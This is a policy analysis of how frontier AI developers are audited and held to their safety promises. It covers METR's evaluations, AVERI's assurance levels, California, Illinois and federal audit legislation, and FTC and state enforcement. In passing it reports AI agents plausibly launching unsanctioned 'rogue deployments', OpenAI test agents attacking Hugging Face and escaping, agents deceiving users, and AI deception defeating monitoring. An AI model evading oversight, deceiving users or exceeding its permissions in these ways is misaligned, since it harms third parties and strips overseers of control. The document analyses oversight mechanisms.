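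Reforms after the crisis still let issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay upfront, and federal law later restricted what else agencies could sell to the companies they rated. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

An AI auditor could face even stronger pressure, because it would have only a handful of possible clients.

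### What METR gets to see

METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, is among the best-known outside evaluators of frontier models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR discloses on its website that these companies have also given it model access and tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argues that there is very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional, unpublished material. METR published both its original review and a version updated to reflect expected changes to Anthropic's report, and explained how the two differed. This is good practice because readers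 can see whether an evaluator softened its opinion after the company responded.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Readers could not have learned this about the whole industry from a single company's system card.

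METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, but the companies kept some control. Each received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. Companies need to protect trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether a company held back evidence because it was sensitive or because it was embarrassing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

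Few evaluators get this much access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access ordinary customers have. The rest worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers could influence when a test took place and what the evaluators published. Most assessments covered a single model at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Some system cards didn't name the evaluators.

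### AVERI's four assurance levels

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. In a paper with Dreksler and others, he proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss |
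|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an online interface, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of models, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
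| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, so they can say little about compliance. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, question staff and check whether the company followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed technology that didn't exist yet. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as verifying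 an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

The paper also argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can miss dangers elsewhere. A public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while an internal version with more permissions has few. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so an audit of released products alone would have missed them. Because systems change after an audit, auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change.

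Brundage and colleagues propose payment rules similar to the Gujarat design. They want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and, from AAL-3 upwards, funding from someone other than the audited company. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has supervised accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

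Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would benefit from more demand for audits. That interest is a reason to look closely at the argument that private auditors should do most of the auditing, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the paper openly states what each level would miss.

### California registers the auditors

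Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to have an audit, as Mondaq explains, although CBS News titled its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own frameworks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The version that became law omitted this requirement.

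AB 1405 deals with who may conduct an audit. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before they offer or carry out an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. Auditors may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

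Auditors must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the limitations of their report. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate independent verification organisations from among auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations will report every year on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence.

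The law also gives companies a reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer could use its audit report to show that it had been careful if it had fixed the faults the audit revealed, but the report would probably hurt its defense if it had ignored them.

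On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. The date for opening the register is unclear, because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027.

California's safeguards look a lot like those that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed a certificate and could lose it for inaccurate work. The independence rules Mondaq describes still let a company choose and pay its auditor, and include no routine back-checks. The state could add back-checks to its criteria for verification organisations, at least for audits a company intends to use in court.

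Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring major frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The bill covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. The auditors have to report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, but they don't have to judge whether that framework is good enough.

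### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require someone to judge that. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it appears not to have advanced since.

The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to. It divides the bigger ones into two groups by their finances over the previous three years:

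| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Compliance with its own framework | Yearly independent audit | Yearly independent audit |
| Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | No licensed verifier required, but the framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

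For the yearly audit, a developer must give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

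A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each verifier would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad one. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether this is enough. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model.

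Verifiers would apply a lenient standard, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, and its developer forecasts $20 billion in benefits. The model could pass, although few people would accept a power station with the same odds. A verifier who put the chance at 3% would fail the same model. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. They would have the same freedom in their estimates that credit-rating agencies had in their assumptions about house prices, and a developer would have an incentive to hire the more optimistic verifier.

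The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like a back-check in Gujarat. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. But the extra assessments are optional, and the developer still chooses its verifier. In a June 2026 framework quoted in the California committee's analysis, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, which is closer to Gujarat's central fund.

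The bill also makes verifiers immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small verifier might not find an insurer, because one disaster could cost far more than it will ever earn. But immunity removes a reason to be careful, which makes the back-checks more important.

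Like SB 53, the bill would leave out capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it.

States would also lose much of their role. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

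### Whether enough auditors exist

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources for such complex work. Their description is harsh but close to accurate, since even METR describes its work with developers as pilots.

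Few audits would be needed. If six companies qualified as very large under the FRONTIER Act, they would need at least twelve assessment reports a year. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat during the two years of the experiment. Finding people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer would be harder. The bill would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, for example to a biosecurity laboratory, and would not require assessments until a year after the first licensed verifier has room for a client.

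Waiting for the profession to mature before requiring audits could take a long time, because few people will train for a job that no client has to pay for. The Illinois law creates some demand for auditors. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that competition between licensed verifiers would improve their methods. In Gujarat, competition mainly made audits cheaper and worse. Competition would help only if verifiers gained business by being accurate, and because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier might go unnoticed for years.

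### State rules and unfinished standards

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objects to state-specific audit rules while the standards are unfinished. The objection is fair for audits that judge whether a safety framework is adequate. If California and Illinois each defined an adequate framework before anyone had agreed on the tests, a developer might pass in one state and fail in the other for no useful reason.

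The lack of outside standards is much less of a problem for checking compliance, because the company's own framework supplies the standard. If the framework promises two outside tests before each release, an auditor can check for them without waiting for an ISO standard. To limit duplication, California's SB 813 lets companies reuse work from similar audits, including those for ISO/IEC 42001, after an analysis of what the earlier audit left out. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which is a management-system standard, would leave out a great deal.

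### Private verifiers or government inspectors

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, objects that private verifiers would replace government review. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also think it is safer not to concentrate all AI oversight in one institution. In their plan, private auditors do the testing, while the government sets minimum standards, licenses the auditors and punishes negligent ones, much as it does in financial auditing.

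But supervising verifiers also takes expertise. An agency that can't hire enough people to examine models may not recognise when a verifier examines them badly. The government testing institutes in Britain and the United States could help by repeating some of the verifiers' tests, which would take far fewer staff than examining every model.

Gottheimer's objection is stronger about decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could report that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and recommend corrections, but the bill doesn't directly require the developer to make them, although later regulations might. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if the catastrophic risk were imminent. Even Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps earlier.

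In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a stricter combination of private testing and government enforcement, modelled on aircraft regulation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold, and the authorities could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Private specialists would still do most of the technical work, but a developer could no longer release a model after a bad report just by promising to improve.

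## Enforcing public promises through consumer protection law

American authorities can already act against some broken safety promises, even if no statute required the company to make them. Most of the power to block a dangerous release, however, depends on laws that have not been passed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The states have similar laws. These laws prohibit a company from attracting customers with false safety claims, though they don't require it to say anything about safety.

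### The test for deception

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. It presumes that explicit claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims about safety. If reasonable people could understand a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Small print may not correct a misleading headline. But the FTC generally doesn't pursue honest opinions or puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously.

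The FTC is also more reluctant to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. AI safety is nearly the opposite case, because customers can observe little of it.

Suppose a developer advertises that two outside teams attack every model's safeguards before release, but then releases a model that only one team has attacked. This would be a fairly easy case because the claim is explicit, it concerns safety, and the contracts with the testing firms would show that it is false. The developer's best defence might be that the promise appeared deep in a technical document that no ordinary customer reads. But the FTC judges a claim by its effect on the people it is aimed at, and a bank's security team may well read such documents before buying.

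A general claim is harder to challenge than a specific one. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's description of safety as "core to our mission". OpenAI could point to almost any safety work as proof, or argue that everybody recognises the phrase as a slogan. The FTC once rejected the second argument from a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other inflated claims more believable. A safety slogan could have the same effect beside an advertisement telling parents that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

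A promise that was true when the company made it doesn't become deceptive just because the company later drops it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving up its commitment to pause, so it would be hard to accuse the company of still pretending to have one. The case would be stronger against a developer that dropped a promise but left it on its website or kept using it to win customers. A customer who had already paid for a long contract because of the promise might also have a claim, since the FTC counts failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice.

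### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The closest precedent for enforcing AI self-assessments comes from data protection. European law restricts sending personal data to countries that protect it less well. From 2000, an American company could receive such data by joining a scheme called Safe Harbor. The company promised to follow a set of privacy principles, certified to the US Department of Commerce every year that it did so, and announced this publicly. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both largely because of American government surveillance.

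Companies joined Safe Harbor voluntarily, but the FTC could treat it as deception if a company falsely claimed to have joined or to follow the principles. The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases, including 39 from the Safe Harbor years. The first came in 2009, about nine years after Safe Harbor began.

Most of these cases were about whether a company was really a member. Hunton's *FTC Announces Settlement with Twelve Companies Falsely Claiming Compliance* describes businesses that still called themselves "current" participants after failing to renew. The FTC noted that they had not necessarily broken any of the privacy principles. The Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges* covers the first three Privacy Shield cases, in which the companies had never completed their certification. An investigator could prove such cases by comparing a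 company's website with the official register, without examining how the company handled data.

Checks on how companies handled data were much rarer. By the time of the European Commission's *Third annual review of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2019), more than 5,000 companies had joined, and the Department of Commerce had just begun to check 30 of them a month. At that rate, it would have needed about 14 years to check them all. These checks mostly covered formalities, such as whether the company's contact person replied and whether its privacy policy was online.

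The FTC had concluded seven Privacy Shield cases since the previous year's review, all involving false claims of participation. Two of the seven companies had also failed to verify, through a self-assessment or an outside review, that their statements about their privacy practices were true. The European Commission had expected more vigorous action on substantive violations. The FTC replied that some investigations were taking longer because it was looking at every possible violation, but it shared too little information for the Europeans to judge its progress.

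The FTC did sometimes accuse companies of breaking the Safe Harbor principles themselves, especially large companies such as Google, Facebook and Myspace. Under Section 5 it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so these cases ended in orders that the companies had to obey in future. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated its 2012 order.

An FTC order can turn a voluntary statement into a binding duty with a serious penalty for violating it, although in Facebook's case this took seven years. Facebook's order also required an outside assessment every two years. PwC, hired by Facebook, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working, even though Facebook had learned in 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

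Enforcement clearly made it riskier for companies to falsely claim a certificate. It is unclear from the record whether certified companies protected data well, because hardly anyone checked. If the FTC treated AI self-assessments the same way, it would probably catch a developer that made up an outside audit, but not one that had a real audit of a weak safety framework.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

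On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers. A senior official described an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The inquiry began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the attack made it more urgent.

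In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are binding requests for information, similar to subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. With the marketing and incident records, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. It also plans to question senior executives under oath.

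The FTC may be able to act without a false promise. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The agency has used its Section 5 powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack, which would apply even to developers that had made no statements about safety.

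The official also said METR would receive a demand. METR doesn't sell a chatbot, so the FTC presumably wants to know what METR has learned about the developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that demands to third parties would come later, and none to METR appears to have become public by early December.

METR's evidence could be valuable because it comes from outside the companies. But METR depends on developers to share confidential material voluntarily, and they may share less if they expect it to reach an enforcement agency. A law that gave auditors a right of access would largely solve this problem.

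The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the agency confirmed the investigation, it had not disclosed whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. No charge or settlement appears to have followed.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

The states have gone further than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. Seven of the eight are Republicans. Kris Kobach of Kansas called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not had a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI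 in state courts* (2026).

The October suits allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and did too little to protect children. Iowa's petition cites parents who say the chatbot encouraged their child to commit suicide, and others who say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Idaho argues that OpenAI gained users and revenue by presenting ChatGPT as a tool that "puts safety first", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Idaho objects to the overall impression OpenAI gave, including the suggestion that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, and not just to that phrase, which might be puffery on its own.

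Several states also cite the escaped agents, but the suits mainly concern a consumer product and its users, and only partly the severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

Florida's complaint cites one precise promise about such risks. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people, that the team got only 1% to 2%, and that OpenAI later dissolved it. A court can check a number more easily than a slogan. But the allegation relies on an article in *The New Yorker*, and OpenAI's 2023 announcement referred to 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so the two figures may be shares of different totals. To win on this point under the usual test for deception, Florida would also have to show that the pledge mattered to people who used ChatGPT.

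The penalties could be large. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In the earlier example of the ten developers, a company gained $50 million by skipping a month of testing. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty, 5,000 violations would cancel that gain. But a court might count far fewer violations or impose much smaller penalties.

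Some states want courts to restrict AI development as well as award money and require honest advertising. Arkansas has asked a court to halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Another demand, described in Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), would restrict work on models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted either request would have to decide what counts as adequate or aligned without an agreed standard.

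OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company. No court appears to have decided any of these claims. On 4 December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the October claims as allegations.

### What deception law can't reach

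Deception cases usually start after something has gone wrong. The FTC only has to show that a claim is likely to mislead, so it can act before anyone gets hurt. But it seldom learns that a promise about a company's internal safety work is false until there is an incident, a leak or a confession. Late enforcement can still help in data protection, where an order can stop a company from misusing data again, but it would do very little for the victims of a biological weapon made with a stolen model.

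Developers also made many of their safety promises to governments rather than consumers. Few people who use ChatGPT for homework have heard of the Seoul commitments, and a developer could argue that its threshold for biological weapons never affected anyone's choice of chatbot. The FTC's presumption that safety claims are material might not help, because the danger is mostly to people other than the buyer. OpenAI's testing, for instance, harmed Hugging Face, and that harm didn't depend on OpenAI's advertising misleading Hugging Face. Repeating safety promises in sales material makes a developer easier to sue, so cautious developers will leave them out.

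Enforcement also depends on who is in office. Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems to focus more on American leadership in AI than on regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The Cato Institute worries instead that the government might impose other sanctions on a company before an FTC case ends in a judgment or settlement. State attorneys general could partly make up for an inactive FTC, but they would not protect companies from an overzealous government.

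### Whether liability discourages honesty

Precise promises are the easiest to enforce under deception law, as they are under SB 53, so developers have a reason to write vaguer ones. Enforcement may also discourage disclosure. Kansas's complaint cites OpenAI's admissions about agents that hacked other companies and deceived their users, and the FTC is asking for records of incidents that the public often knows about because developers reported them. Other companies may decide to publish less, or to monitor their agents less closely so that they have less to publish.

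Defenders of liability can answer that an accurate incident report isn't deceptive. OpenAI's difficulty is that its admissions contrast with its earlier assurances, and a company that had always been frank about the danger would have less to fear from a deception claim. But an honest report can still be evidence for claims of unfairness, negligence or public nuisance, which don't require a false statement.

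Privacy Shield is more encouraging, because more than 5,000 companies joined even though they could be prosecuted for false claims. They joined because certification gave them an easy way to receive European data. AI developers get much less in return for a precise safety promise. Large customers or governments could change that by buying only from companies that make such promises.

A law can also prevent developers from staying silent by requiring them to report. California's SB 53 requires some reporting and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A state could go further and require every developer to report whether an outside team had tested its security in the past year by trying to steal its model weights, when, and with what result. A developer that had skipped the test would have to admit it, run the test, or lie and risk a lawsuit. Liability would then encourage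 accurate answers, because leaving the question blank would also break the law.

A required report works only if the law sets the questions, instead of leaving them to the developer. Even then, it can discourage testing, since "not tested" may look better to customers than "tested and failed". For the most important dangers, the law would have to require developers to run the tests as well as report the results.
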